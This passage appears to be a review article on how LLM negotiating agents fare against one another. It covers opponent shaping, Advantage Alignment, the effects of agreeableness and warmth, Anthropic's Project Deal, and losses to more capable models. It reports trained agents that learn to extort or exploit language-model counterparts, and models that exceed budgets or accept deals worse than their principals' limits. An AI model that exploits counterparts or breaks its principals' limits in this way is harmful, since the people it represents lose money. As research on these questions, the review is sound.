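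LOLA can also go wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each expects the other to be an ordinary learner that will adapt to it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) illustrates this with two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem. Each pedals forwards, expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off. Two hard bargainers can deadlock for the same reason.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) was the first study to try opponent shaping with language-model agents, using Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and got 1 point each per round. When an ordinary learner faced a shaper, it got 0.10 and the shaper got 3.96, although the learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back in stages while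 the learner kept cooperating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also used shaping to help both players. In the stag hunt, where each player does best if both choose the riskier option, adding a shaper raised both players' scores from 1.30 to 3.96. In their exploitation experiments, however, the target kept learning during the contest. A language model with fixed settings isn't vulnerable in quite this way, but it may become vulnerable if its developer retrains it on past negotiations.

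### How Advantage Alignment works

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, and even a small language model has billions. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that achieves a similar effect with much less computation by changing only the score that training assigns to each move.

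The score uses a quantity called the advantage. Piche and colleagues calculate it as how much more a player earns from a given round onwards than it earned, on average, in other games with the same hands. An ordinary learner becomes more likely to repeat moves with a positive advantage. With Advantage Alignment, the score for the first player's move in round *t* is

*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* × *A*₂(*t*) × (*γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …).

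*A*₁(*t*) is the player's own advantage, which an ordinary learner would use alone. *A*₂(*t*) is the counterpart's advantage in the same round. The bracket is the sum of the player's own advantages from earlier rounds, and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, gives the most recent ones more weight. *β* sets the weight of the extra term.

Suppose *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. A generous move costs the player 1 and gains the counterpart 5, and a greedy move does the reverse. The score for each move then depends on how the earlier round went:

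| | Earlier advantage of +2 | Earlier advantage of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generous move | +7.1 | −9.1 |
| Greedy move | −7.1 | +9.1 |

With the ordinary score alone, the generous move would get −1 and the greedy move +1 in both columns. The extra term makes the agent learn to be generous after it has done well and greedy after it has done badly, which is close to tit-for-tat. The formula measures the player's gains rather than the counterpart's intentions, so a gain from luck can be counted as good treatment. Comparing games with the same hands removes one source of luck.

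Duque and colleagues derive the extra term, which isn't meant to make the agent altruistic, by assuming that the counterpart chooses moves with higher expected payoffs more often. An agent that is generous after good rounds makes it more profitable for the counterpart to give it good rounds. They also prove that LOLA implicitly does something similar.

*β* needs careful tuning. When Piche and colleagues set it to zero, every run produced greedy agents. If it is too high, an agent can raise its score by doing badly, because the product of its own losses and the counterpart's losses is positive.

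The calculation also requires both players' scores during training. These are easy to get when an agent trains against copies of itself, but a firm could rarely get them from a real counterpart. Once trained, the agent needs only the information any other player would have.

### How well reciprocity protects an agent

Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 points per round with copies of themselves, compared with the 27.5 that greedy agents earned against each other. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2, only 1.3 less than a greedy agent would have. In one game shown in the paper, the agent asked for more after its counterpart had been greedy, then cooperated again once the counterpart did.

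Whether that small loss is worth accepting depends on the other agents. By the figures in the table, an Advantage Alignment agent earns more on average than a greedy one if at least about 10% of its counterparts are also Advantage Alignment agents and the rest are greedy. A cooperator never does better than a greedy agent in any mix of the two. The comparison is slightly optimistic for Advantage Alignment, since Piche and colleagues paired each Advantage Alignment agent only with a copy from the same training run. Agents from different runs might have found it harder to cooperate.

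The researchers also trained a fresh Qwen agent against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, as they had done against GPT-OSS-120B. It found no profitable way to exploit them and ended up cooperating. It could send the same kinds of messages as the learner that had fooled GPT-OSS-120B, so its failure is good evidence that the defence works against more than simple greed, though it doesn't guarantee that other attacks would fail.

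One reason for doubt is that an agent's ability to adapt can make it exploitable. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many different opponents in the prisoner's dilemma until it could infer an opponent's strategy during a game and choose the most profitable response. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, because the first would always settle for the best response available. An agent can resist extortion only if it sometimes gives up a small gain to punish an unfair counterpart. Advantage Alignment may teach some of this behaviour, but Piche and colleagues didn't test their agents against a trained extortioner.

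Weis and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to greed. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents also learned to cooperate if they played half their games against other learners and half against opponents with randomly chosen strategies. They went back to defecting when they trained only against each other, or when the researchers told them whom they were facing. Piche and colleagues had their agents play some games against older versions of themselves, but without the extra term this didn't prevent greed, and the old copies may have been too similar to one another. Weis and colleagues used small networks and a single game, so varied opponents might not have the same effect on language models.

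### Reciprocators and pushovers

Reciprocity protects the agent that uses it, but not necessarily a deferential counterpart. In Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1. Piche and colleagues call this partial exploitation.

Failed training runs may account for most of that gap. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. If those two did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents did, the other six averaged about 43 and the cooperators they faced about 44. Two runs also produced greedy agents in Split No-Comm, but there the same calculation still leaves a gap, with the successful agents getting about 131 and the cooperators about 114. The successful agents had evidently learned that some counterparts don't retaliate.

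A newer method shows the same behaviour more starkly. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched by computer for a learning rule that would earn the most over a series of prisoner's dilemma games. Agents using the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and pairs from different training runs behaved similarly. But against an ordinary learner, an agent using the rule cooperated only 16.4% of the time by the end, while the learner cooperated 92.9% of the time. Skilled reciprocators can therefore look very cooperative in self-play and still exploit an agent that concedes easily.

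### How reliable the method is

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents, so it is risky to rely on the method without testing each trained agent. The failure seems at least partly technical. The software's probabilities during training stopped matching the ones it used to generate text, which led to bad updates and badly formatted answers. Better software might fix this without any change to the method.

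The method also failed on Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Piche and colleagues had reused the settings they chose for Qwen, so the failure shows that the method needs tuning for each model, not that it can work only on Qwen.

Lee and colleagues had more trouble with the original version for small networks, failing to reproduce its prisoner's dilemma result in all six runs. Duque and colleagues hadn't released the code for that experiment or stated its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the experiment, and the failure may come from a detail they couldn't recover. Still, it makes the original result less certain. Piche and colleagues released their code for language models, so their work should be easier to check.

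Telling a model to play tit-for-tat takes less compute than training it to reciprocate. Piche and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, and spelled out what counted as cooperation and defection in each game. The prompt worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games. A model this small may have failed to follow the instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a prompt would be enough for a current frontier model.

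Trust-and-Split also makes reciprocity easier than most negotiations do. After each round, both players learn exactly who lied and who was greedy, and they usually have another round in which to respond. Someone buying a used bicycle may never find out whether the seller lied, and may never deal with that seller again. The game has no outside option, so the agents couldn't defend themselves by walking away.

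With more than two players, it is harder to punish one without hurting the others. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) found that a single shaper exploited its counterparts in every three-player game they tried but had mixed success with four or five players. Duque and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a game where seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the group takes too many. Five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, while the best of the other methods scored 0.94. They reported the best of ten training runs, though, so a typical agent would probably do worse.

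## When accommodating agents do well

Accommodating agents can do well because conceding part of the surplus is better than losing all of it when talks fail. Studies that count only completed deals overstate how well hard bargainers do, because they leave out those bargainers' failed negotiations. When researchers included the failures, accommodating agents sometimes earned more than tough ones.

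### Agreeable personalities

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, prompted copies of GPT-4-turbo to be high or low on one of the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists most often use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each of the ten resulting types played every type, including itself. In 1,000 games, two agents had to split $100. In another 500, they had to split ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. If they hadn't agreed after six rounds, both got nothing.

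The highly agreeable agents had the highest average payoffs, but they were also the easiest to exploit and didn't gain an advantage over any type of agent. When they reached a deal with disagreeable agents on how to split the $100, the disagreeable agents got an average of $67 if they made the first offer and $59 if they didn't.

Both results can be true because many games ended without a deal. Only 64.3% of the $100 games ended in agreement, so the average agent earned about $32 per game. An agent that took $63 from every deal would need to close 51% of its games to match that. When disagreeable agents made the first offer, they reached no deals with three of the ten types, including their own. To reach 51% overall, they would have needed to close 73% of their games with the other seven. The real threshold was probably higher, because $63 is what they took from the most exploitable type.

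The mix of opponents therefore matters as much here as it did for Hard in the payoff table. Noh and Chang made all ten types equally common. If most opponents had been agreeable, the disagreeable agents would have lost fewer deals and might well have earned the most.

Ultimatums were also riskier than game theory predicts. In theory, whoever makes the last offer can demand $99 of the $100, since $1 is better than nothing. But in 64 of the 130 fruit-and-crepe games that reached the final round, an agent rejected the last offer and got nothing.

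Being agreeable reduced earnings less when there were several things to trade. One agent valued a crepe at $3, a banana at $2 and an apple at $1, and the other valued them in the opposite order. Each got $30 if they split everything evenly, but $40 if each took all of its favourite item and they shared the bananas. In these games, 89% of negotiations ended in a deal, and agreeable agents earned about as much per deal as disagreeable ones. Disagreeable agents sometimes took more from their counterparts without earning more. Having several things to trade may also explain why o3-mini could be so generous in Smithline and colleagues' game and still have little regret.

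Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, found that the more agreeable agents were prompted to be, the lower they scored in a different setting, an angry dispute between a buyer and a seller over a jersey bought online. The agents had to settle a refund, some bad reviews and an apology. The result held for GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 248 similar disputes between people, agreeableness had no significant effect on the score.

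Consistent with the explanation above, agreeableness had no significant effect on whether the agents accepted an offer or walked away, so agreeable agents apparently gave up points without saving any deals. However, the researchers also gave the apology more weight in agreeable agents' scores, which may account for some of the loss.

Prompting a model to be agreeable may not change it much. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that in teams of language models, prompts for low agreeableness had large effects but prompts for high agreeableness did not. The paper's explanation is that training has already made the models about as cooperative as a prompt can make them. If the same is true in bargaining, Noh and Chang's results are better evidence about the harm from making a model disagreeable than about the benefit of making it more agreeable.

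### Warmth and dominance

In early 2025, MIT researchers ran a much larger test, a competition in which people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The main result was that warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026).

In the first round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for more than 180,000 negotiations in total. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their prompts differed. A language model then rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertively pursuing one's own interests).

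Warm agents made more deals in all four tasks. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much more or less an agent earned if its prompt was 50 points warmer. A failed negotiation counted as $0 in the price tasks and 500 points in the contract tasks.

| Task | Average earnings | Effect of warmth, all negotiations | Effect of warmth, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table price | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
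| Chair price | $28 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents earned less per deal (though the $1 difference for the chair could be chance) but more overall because, as in Noh and Chang's games, they lost fewer deals. Failures were common, at 25% to 37% of negotiations depending on the task. The buyer of the chair could get a similar one from a shop for $120, and the seller could return it for $40, so each failed chair negotiation wasted a possible surplus of $80.

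The agents also filled in a questionnaire about how satisfied they were with each negotiation. Counterparts' ratings averaged around 5, and making an agent 50 points warmer raised its counterpart's rating by roughly a quarter to half a point. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the difference was at most 0.02, so warm agents evidently pleased their counterparts by reaching agreement, and their manner added almost nothing.

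Dominance helped with the price of the chair about as much as warmth did, but had no significant effect on average earnings in the other three tasks. An agent could also be both warm and dominant. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, and to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value". In one negotiation it was friendly throughout but not deferential, selling the chair for $126, with a small cushion as a bonus, to a buyer who could have got a similar chair at the shop for $120.

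The agent "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for "ruthless tactics", was dominant but not warm. In one negotiation, a buyer offered it $125 for a chair, which was $5 more than the shop charged and $85 more than the agent could get by returning the chair. The agent insisted on $140, and the buyer left. It struggled to earn much overall because its counterparts often walked away.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its priorities and set a walk-away point before bargaining. The ranking also counted the counterpart's satisfaction, so NegoMate didn't win on earnings alone. Some other agents did well by using technical tricks on their counterparts.

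The evidence for the benefits of warmth has limits. Participants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations. GPT-4o-mini is also unusually likely to lose deals, as its results in TERMS-Bench showed. A model that already reaches agreement 99% of the time has little to gain from warmth, and may still get worse terms because of it.

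### Aggressive offers that cost little

In Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, the most aggressive traders did best. The researchers tested Bayesian agents alongside the 216 people and the language models. These agents are programs that use probabilities to work out what the other players want. A Bayesian agent starts by treating every possible set of chip values as equally likely. Each time another player accepts or refuses a trade, it rules out the values that don't fit that choice. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

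These agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused. Groups of Bayesian agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54% to 69%.

Aggressive offers carried little risk in this game because a refusal used up only one of nine turns, and nobody could end the talks. The Bayesian agents also accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off, so their aggressive offers went to very accommodating counterparts. People might have refused the same offers as unfair, since they tended to propose swapping about equal numbers of chips.

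The higher total isn't necessarily a reward for aggression either. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Suppose a blue chip is worth 90 cents to the buyer and 20 cents to the seller:

| Price of five blue chips | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three green chips | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| Five green chips | $2.00 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| Eight green chips | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |

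The price of a trade only determines how the players split the gain. The Bayesian groups probably did better mainly because they were good at moving chips to the players who valued them most, and an agent could do that while asking for less.

GPT-4o's cautious trades were closer to the last row. It often offered more chips than it asked for, and some of its proposals would have left it worse off. Because they traded early, GPT-4o agents often ran out of the chips they needed for a better trade later, so their concessions hurt them even without an exploitative counterpart. Qian and colleagues also suggest that people who realise they are dealing with such a model may bargain harder.

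### When both sides press for more

Two agents that both press for more can name prices too far apart for a deal. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?*, using double auctions with ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In each auction, three buyers and three sellers, all running on the same model, each named one price at the same time. They couldn't talk or change their prices. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

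In one condition, agents knew only their own limit and how the buyers and sellers ranked by theirs. In another, they also knew everyone's exact limits. These are the total gains for four of the models, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

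The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains even when given exact limits. But with this information, every model asked for prices further above its costs when selling, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below its limits when buying.

Suppose a seller will accept 40 and a buyer will pay 100. With only rankings, the seller might ask 65 and the buyer might bid 75, so they trade at 70 and each gains 30. If each knows the other's limit, the seller might ask 85 and the buyer might bid 55, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

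Either side could have made this deal happen by yielding. If the seller had asked 50, the two would have traded at 52.5, a gain of 12.5 for the seller and 47.5 for the buyer. Yielding is the best response to a counterpart that won't yield, but it also makes the counterpart's stubbornness profitable.

Erdogan and colleagues also found losses when different models played each other. They paired four of the models, and all six pairings did worse in auctions with exact limits, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

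Pressing for more did help in another of their games, in which two agents traded goods and could exchange up to eight messages. The researchers counted "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's own gain but lower both the counterpart's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for this, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 such offers per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. The total shrank, but a principal represented by the second agent would have been better off.

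A chance to reply can also make agents less greedy. In a third game, a buyer and a seller who knew each other's limits bargained over a single price. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal as 4 × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is one side's share of the surplus. An even split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores 0.36. When the agents had only two messages, enough for one offer and one answer, Claude Opus 5.5's deals averaged 0.24. When they had six, the same model that had priced itself out of so many auctions averaged 0.92, close to an even split.

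Deals can be very uneven even when the agreement rate is high. When Grok 4.7 had six messages, exact limits raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, as one side yielded nearly everything.

None of these experiments varied how accommodating the agents were. They are good evidence that deals can fail when both sides push hard, but only indirect evidence that a more accommodating agent would earn more.

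### When yielding pays

Yielding makes most sense when deadlock is likely and expensive. Suppose a firm agent gets $63 of $100 whenever it makes a deal, while a yielding agent gets $37 but makes a deal in 90% of its negotiations. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the yielding agent earns more on average whenever the firm one makes a deal less than 53% of the time. If both have an outside option worth $20, the firm agent needs a deal only 36% of the time to earn as much as the yielding one. If the outside option is worth $40, an agent that accepts $37 ends up $3 worse off than if it had walked away.

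Firmness doesn't always cause deadlock, though. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer that conceded most slowly also closed the most deals. An agent can concede slowly and still concede enough to reach an agreement, which "The Art of the Deal" wouldn't do.

When agents negotiate repeatedly, a concession has more time to benefit the one who made it. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite research on people in which satisfaction with one negotiation predicted better economic results in the next, but also evidence that pride in a good result can hurt later performance. The MIT competition couldn't test these effects in language models because its negotiations were all one-off. A counterpart that remembers a concession may concede something in return, or it may hold out for another.

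Future dealings therefore help only if enough counterparts reciprocate. As a rough estimate from Piche and colleagues' results in Trust-and-Split, cooperating unconditionally beats greed only when more than about 59% of counterparts reciprocate, assuming the rest are greedy. For an agent that reciprocates, the threshold is about 10%.

Within a single negotiation, a concession is easier to justify when the negotiator gives up little and the counterpart offers something in return. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an older study in which agreeable people did worse when haggling over one issue but not when they could trade across several. Noh and Chang found much the same pattern in their agents.

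Whatever the other conditions, an accommodating agent needs a firm lower limit, or it may save deals that are worse than no deal. Even recent models don't always stay within such a limit. In the single-price game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it had no information about its counterpart's limit. The rate was 5.6% when it had information about whether a profitable deal was possible, and zero when it had the counterpart's exact limit.

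## Stronger agents against weaker ones in markets

A weak agent can lose money to a counterpart that isn't trying to exploit it. An agent that is better at judging what things are worth will tend to get better terms, even when it is friendly and honest. In a payoff table, the weaker agent's losses look the same as losses caused by deference. A principal may also find them hard to spot, since nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

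### The price of a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured these losses in a market for real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Their answers became their agents' instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees.

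Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed. They exchanged goods according to the results of one all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

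Participants got Opus or Haiku at random, so the Opus users had no systematic advantage in their belongings or instructions. Anthropic could compare prices for the same item across markets because 161 items sold at least twice. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect was roughly an eighth of the mean. In the market that counted, participants averaged about five purchases and sales each, so losing $2.50 on every deal would cost someone about $13.

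Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which Anthropic acknowledges may have inflated the price estimates. The company assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers. If so, part of its advantage came from finding them rather than from bargaining.

Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 for Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that Anthropic estimated for the same item. Haiku may have done particularly badly against Opus, but Haiku buyers may also have bought more expensive items.

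A seller can lose money by asking too little, before any buyer pushes for a lower price. In one market, a Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. In another, an Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. The asking prices already differed by $20, two-thirds of the final $30 difference. Anthropic chose this example as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

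Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers in an earlier experiment. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate prices for electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated. To measure the effect of a capability gap, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three other models as the weak ones. The table covers 39 cases in which every pairing made a deal.

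| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

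The 14% is the fall in the average selling price, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as a loss of profit. The loss of profit must be larger. Suppose an item lists at 100 and costs the seller 70. A 6% discount leaves a profit of 24, while a 17% discount leaves 13, slightly more than half as much. The average price in the table's first row was about $1.4 million, so expensive real estate must dominate these percentages.

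The choice of seller also mattered more than the choice of buyer across the full set of models. The discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling. In Project Deal, the two roles mattered about equally. One possible reason for the difference is that the retail price here gave both sides a common starting point, so they haggled mostly over how far the seller would come down. Items in Project Deal, such as a used ruby or a broken bicycle, had no such price.

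A seller's total profit depends on how many deals it closes as well as how much it makes on each. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed relatively few deals, whereas GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models sold often but made little on each sale. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale with number of sales, and its total profit was 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

### Whether principals notice

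Participants in Project Deal judged the results of all four markets before learning which one counted or how they differed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

These averages could hide unfairness if one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other meant unfair to the buyer. Deals in which a Haiku agent sold too cheaply would then pull the average in one direction, and deals in which it paid too much would pull it in the other. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem. Opus users rated their deals about 0.2 points higher on another seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

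Participants also ranked the four bundles of items their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to show that nobody noticed. Even if two-thirds of all such people preferred the Opus result, a standard test on 28 of them would detect the preference only about 38% of the time.

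People also had good reasons to rank the bundles by something other than price. Someone may sensibly prefer overpaying by $3 for a book they love to getting a bargain on one they'll never open. But these participants were unusually well placed to spot a bad price because they could compare results for the same belongings across markets, whereas a principal would ordinarily see only one result. The agent's own account may not help either, since Takenami and colleagues' buyers often reported being more satisfied after a high opening price that made them pay more.

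Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured losses without relying on anyone to notice them. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could score how well each agent represented them. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking matched the employee's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing.

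The agents traded well, and most of the market's shortfall came from what they didn't know about their principals. An agent can bargain perfectly and still buy the wrong book, and no defence against hard bargainers will fix that. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

A broken limit is much easier to notice than a poor split. Stanford HAI describes a buyer with a $500 budget for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent got a discount but still paid $900. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study with Zhu and Sun, would not trust an AI to negotiate a car purchase and advises consumers to use these agents mainly to look up information. Pei's advice dates from June 2025, and developers have replaced those models several times since, but a poor split would be as hard to see with a newer model.

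### More to share and more to take

A stronger counterpart isn't always bad for a weak agent, because it may find a trade that the weak agent would have missed. Suppose two weak agents could create 100 units of value between them but manage only 60, which they split evenly. One principal then switches to a stronger agent, and the total rises to 80. If the stronger agent takes 45, the weak one gets 35, which is 5 more than before even though its share fell from 50% to 44%. If the stronger agent takes 55, the weak one gets 25, which is 5 less than before.

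*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests up to ten agents at a time in three games: allocating items, bargaining over a treaty and agreeing on a shared budget. Stronger agents increased the total value but also took more from weaker ones. The researchers report that play turns from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. The treaty game was the most robust to unequal agents, so the rules of a negotiation can offer a weak agent some protection. The researchers conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

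One measure of capability was a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Voters may favour agreeable answers. If agreeableness made models easy to exploit, some highly rated models should have lost out, but higher-rated models generally took more from the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that deferential models are exploited, because the ratings also reflect skill, which could outweigh the effect of agreeableness.

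Giving models more room to reason did not reliably get them better deals. Sarker and colleagues, however, found that reasoning prevented most of GPT-5.4 Mini's bad agreements. Both results could hold if reasoning mainly prevents blunders, such as accepting less than the outside option. Once an agent stops making these blunders, more reasoning may help little, because further gains depend on facts about the counterpart that the agent can't work out alone.

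General capability also doesn't determine which agent gets the larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) put models in a supply-chain bargaining game with private information. More capable models created more value, but the split varied a lot between providers, and the provider could matter more than a difference in capability. Self-play behaviour didn't carry over directly to games against other companies' models, and the paper advises firms to simulate the exact pairing they expect before letting an agent negotiate. These results fit the cycle among providers that Smithline and colleagues found. Project Deal could not have detected a provider effect, because both of its models came from Anthropic.

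Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, ranked 13 models with cases from a business-school negotiation course. Every model played every other in both roles. Their ranking uses the difference between the two sides' surplus shares, so a narrow advantage counts for less than a rout. It estimates a skill *θ* for each model and assumes that the expected difference in shares when model *i* meets model *j* is

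*g*(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + first-speaker effect + role effect),

where *g* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result within its possible range. The extra terms stop a model from gaining rank because it spoke first or had the easier role. GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a single price. When the negotiation covered several terms, the leading models were too close to separate.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 against MBA students at the end of their negotiation course. In 68 completed negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In a job negotiation with seven terms, GPT-5 and the students each played both roles, and the students had just had coaching on this kind of problem. The students captured 53.8% of the surplus across 40 deals, which is not significantly different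 from half. These figures exclude the 7% to 8% of negotiations that failed.

These students could hardly have been trained to defer, as a chatbot might be, yet they lost on price to a counterpart that was not built to exploit them. So a 20-percentage-point gap between two agents would not be enough to show that the loser was deferential.

### Weak or deferential?

Project Deal assigned models at random, so its results show that having Haiku as an agent caused the losses, but not why. Haiku may have misjudged prices, overlooked better buyers or given in too easily. Comparing models of different sizes narrows the possibilities a little. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Because all six came from one developer and one generation,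 the gap is less likely to come from differences in how agreeable training made them, though a larger model may be firmer as well as more skilled.

A deferential agent should err in its counterpart's favour, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weak models, did so more than any other model. It exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8% as a buyer and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. But as a buyer with a small budget, it was also especially prone to deadlock. It kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. An agent that gives in under pressure wouldn't do this, so the model may instead have been losing track of its position, which could easily cause both mistakes.

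Keeping to a limit is partly a separate skill from getting a good price. As a buyer, o3 got the best discounts in that study but exceeded its budget 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

*PieArena* also suggests that models accept bad deals partly through incompetence. Before the main tests, the researchers screened out models that agreed to deals when no price could suit both sides, so the ranking excludes the most pliable candidates. Of the 13 that remained, four accepted deals worse than their outside options in more than 1% of cases. Three of those four also had low accuracy when calculating the value of a deal, at 5.4% for GPT-4.1, 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.3% for Grok 3. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were almost always right. The researchers suspect that some models favour closing a deal over protecting their interests, but bad arithmetic would also explain these acceptances.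 It can't be the full explanation, though, because even GPT-4.1 respected its outside option 97.8% of the time.

The same team gave each model extra software that tracked what both sides seemed to want and helped it plan each round. Claude Opus 4.5's joint gain in self-play rose from 80% to 90% of the maximum, passing the 87% that pairs of students achieved. GPT-5 was already at 96% and barely improved. Joint gains don't measure whether an agent concedes too much, but the weaker models also narrowed the gap in cross-play. Their difficulty was apparently more with organising information than with holding firm, although software that plans tactics might also make an agent firmer.

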